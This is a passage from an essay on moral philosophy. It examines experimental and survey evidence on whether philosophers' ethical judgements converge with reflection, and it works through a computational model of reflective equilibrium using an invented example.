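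This is experimental evidence for Velleman's complaint that the same facts can affect people differently depending on how they represent them. The second scenario's result is more encouraging for idealisers. People who had just answered a similar question with the opposite wording were less swayed by the new wording, and their choices moved closer to an even split. An advisor who considered the facts in several forms might therefore depend less on any one form. But participants may have wanted to be consistent with their previous answer, in which case the first wording was still influencing them.

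One possible defence of the participants is that they read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman credit this explanation to David Mandel. They reply that, if so, the wording should have had the same effect in both scenarios, and less effect on experts, who knew the numbers were meant to be exact.

This time, the order of the cases made no significant difference to philosophers' views on the Doctrine of the Double Effect (59% endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second). Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that differences in the other cases and the instruction to reflect might explain this, but the most striking result of 2012 now has less support than the basic order effect.

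Later evidence suggests that the trolley problem is unusually sensitive to question order. The PhilPapers Survey, an online poll of academic philosophers, included both trolley cases in 2020. Among philosophers who said one should not push the man, 67% favoured switching if they answered the question about pushing first, and 84% if they answered it second. But the survey's organisers predicted order effects for nine other pairs of questions, such as those on personal identity and teletransportation, and found none. They then compared every pair of the survey's 100 questions in both orders. Two of the 9,900 comparisons passed a threshold that about one would pass by chance, and one of the two was the trolley pair.

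Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) describes an experiment by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann on five other biases in laypeople and expert moral philosophers. In one scenario, a shark swims towards five swimmers, and participants were asked about either how many people are saved or how many are killed. Horvath and Wiegmann found that some of the biases affected even the experts, though they had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases.

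A minute or two at a computer is nothing like the reflection that Brandt or Rawls had in mind, so these experiments can't refute a claim about ideal agents. But they do undermine a common reason for believing it. If people's answers became steadier as they learned more philosophy and thought for longer, it would be reasonable to expect ideal reflection to remove the remaining differences. The trolley experiments found no such trend. Schwitzgebel also pointed out that an answer might become steady for the wrong reason. For example, philosophers who learned about the order effect might try harder to be consistent, and so hold more firmly to whatever they said first.

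### Eleven years of argument

The PhilPapers Survey also provides evidence about longer reflection, because some philosophers took it in both 2009 and 2020. The table shows which general theory of right action these philosophers favoured in each year, counting only those who chose a single option. Deontologists emphasise duties and constraints, consequentialists judge acts by their results, and virtue ethicists start from good character.

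| Question | Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of right action | Deontology | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| | Consequentialism | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| | Virtue ethics | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Trolley problem | Switch | 74.8% | 67.4% |
| | Don't switch | 6.2% | 10.7% |
| Are there objective moral truths? | Moral realism | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| | Moral anti-realism | 30.6% | 27.6% |

The 2020 form made it easier to endorse several answers at once, which probably explains part of the fall in single answers. This matters less when comparing only people who chose one of the listed theories of right action. The chance that two of them, picked at random, would favour the same theory was about 35% in 2009 and 34% in 2020. The minimum with three options is about 33%, so they were still almost evenly divided after eleven more years. Among people who chose one of the two answers to the trolley problem, the share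 who favoured switching fell from 92% to 86%. The majority grew slightly only on moral realism.

Most changes between the two surveys were small, which fits the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. But the totals would also stay the same if equal numbers moved in opposite directions. And many respondents work on logic or the history of philosophy and may have hardly thought about ethics between the surveys.

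The 1,785 philosophers who completed the full 2020 survey agreed much more on some practical questions than on theory. About 82% thought abortion in the first trimester was permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75% thought capital punishment was impermissible. On the question closest to Ingrid's, 53% favoured an objective list theory of well-being, on which some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Only 19% favoured desire satisfaction theories, which include most full information accounts.

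Specialists favour some views more than their colleagues do, but specialising may not be the cause. About 78% of philosophers of religion who gave one of the two main answers believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Many of them probably entered the field because they already believed. Similarly, specialists in normative ethics favoured deontology more often than others did (49% against 37%). Reflection could explain this, but so could a tendency for deontologists to choose ethics.

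Even the agreement on abortion and punishment is weak evidence that reflection converges. More than half the respondents worked in the United States, and about four fifths belonged to the analytic tradition of philosophy, so their agreement could come from shared education or politics. It would be stronger evidence if people who began with very different values had reached the same views independently.

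### Reflective equilibrium as a calculation

In a simulation, the modeller can choose how far apart the agents' views are at the start. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned Rawls's method into rules that a computer can follow. The model consists of a list of sentences, their negations and a fixed set of arguments linking them. An agent's *commitments* are the sentences she currently accepts. They may conflict, but she can't accept both a sentence and its negation. A *theory* is a consistent set of sentences that she uses as principles.

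The achievement function scores a combination of commitments *C* and theory *T*:

*Z* = α_A × account(*C*, *T*) + α_S × systematicity(*T*) + α_F × faithfulness(*C*, *C*₀).

*C*₀ stands for the agent's initial commitments, and the three weights add up to 1. Each of the three measures is 1 − *x*², where *x* is a fraction that grows as the agent does worse.

- For account, which measures how well the theory fits the commitments, each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs one point. Each sentence that the theory implies but the agent has no view about costs 0.3. *x* is the total divided by the number of sentences, not counting negations separately.
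- For systematicity, *x* is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences that follow from the theory, including the principles themselves. A theory with one principle therefore gets full marks.
- For faithfulness, each initial commitment that the agent has dropped or reversed costs one point, and new commitments cost nothing. *x* is again the total divided by the number of sentences.

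The agent begins with her initial commitments and chooses the theory with the highest score. Holding that theory fixed, she then chooses the commitments with the highest score. She repeats these two steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change.

Suppose Ingrid is comparing only friendship and knowledge, and has considered three choices. She would postpone an experiment to visit a sick friend and miss a conference to attend a friend's wedding. But she would accept the research post, which would take her away from her friends. The model contains these three judgements and two possible principles, that friendship always comes first and that knowledge always does. She has no initial view about either principle.

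The friendship principle contradicts her judgement about the post and implies two things she has no view about, namely that friendship always comes first and that knowledge doesn't. Its penalty is 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6 out of 5, so its account score is 1 − 0.32² ≈ 0.90. Its systematicity is 1. She could instead use her three judgements themselves as the theory. This gives a better account score (about 0.99), but systematicity falls to 0.84 because she now has three principles. Which theory she chooses, and whether she then gives up the research post, depends on the weights. (The example and the weights are invented.)

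| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Where Ingrid ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Friendship always comes first, so she should turn down the post |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Friendship always comes first, but she keeps the post as an unexplained exception |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | She rejects both principles and keeps her three judgements |

In each case Ingrid starts with the same judgements and follows the rules correctly. Beisbart, Betz and Brun don't claim that reason dictates one set of weights. Someone has to decide how much simplicity matters compared with keeping her present judgements, so these weights raise the same problem as the weights on her goals. The modeller also chose the penalty of 0.3, the squaring, and the arguments that link the sentences.

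### From many starting points

Suppose that, in the same example, everyone uses the weights in the first row and has a firm view on all three choices, so that there are eight possible combinations of views. Anyone who favours friendship in at least two of the choices will adopt the friendship principle, and everyone else will adopt the knowledge principle. If two people begin with combinations picked at random, the chance that they have identical views about the choices rises from one in eight before they adopt a principle to one in two afterwards.

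But reflection also makes some people disagree more. A colleague might agree with Ingrid about visiting the sick friend and taking the post, but go to the conference instead of the wedding. Before reflection they disagree about one choice, and afterwards about all three. Averaged over all pairs, two people disagree about one and a half choices both before and after reflection. So whether reflection has brought people together depends on whether one counts identical views or the total amount of disagreement.

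Andreas Freivogel investigated convergence in the full model in *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023). He was responding to the worry that reflective equilibrium is too weak to justify anything if people with different views can follow it and still disagree. His simulations increased agreement among the agents but didn't lead them all to the same endpoint. Freivogel concluded that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one position without justifying every position. This gives some support to the idea that a procedure can rule out many rankings without selecting a unique one.

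The result has been shown only for agents like the simulated ones, which all know the same arguments and whose concerns never change through experience. The model therefore leaves out how months in the laboratory or the hills could alter Ingrid's values. Freivogel and Sebastian Cacean later compared several versions of the model, including some in which an agent can revise only a little at a time. Such comparisons can show whether a result depends on a particular rule, but not which rules a person ought to follow.

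The sentences in the model also don't have to be about values. The computer would treat judgements about planets the same way, because it works only with the logical relations between sentences. When simulated agents agree, it is because they use the same arguments and all favour simple theories. Real people may not share that preference. A person who cares about many different things might reasonably put little weight on systematicity. If Ingrid uses the weights in the third row and her cousin uses those in the first, they could start with identical judgements and still end up disagreeing about the research post.
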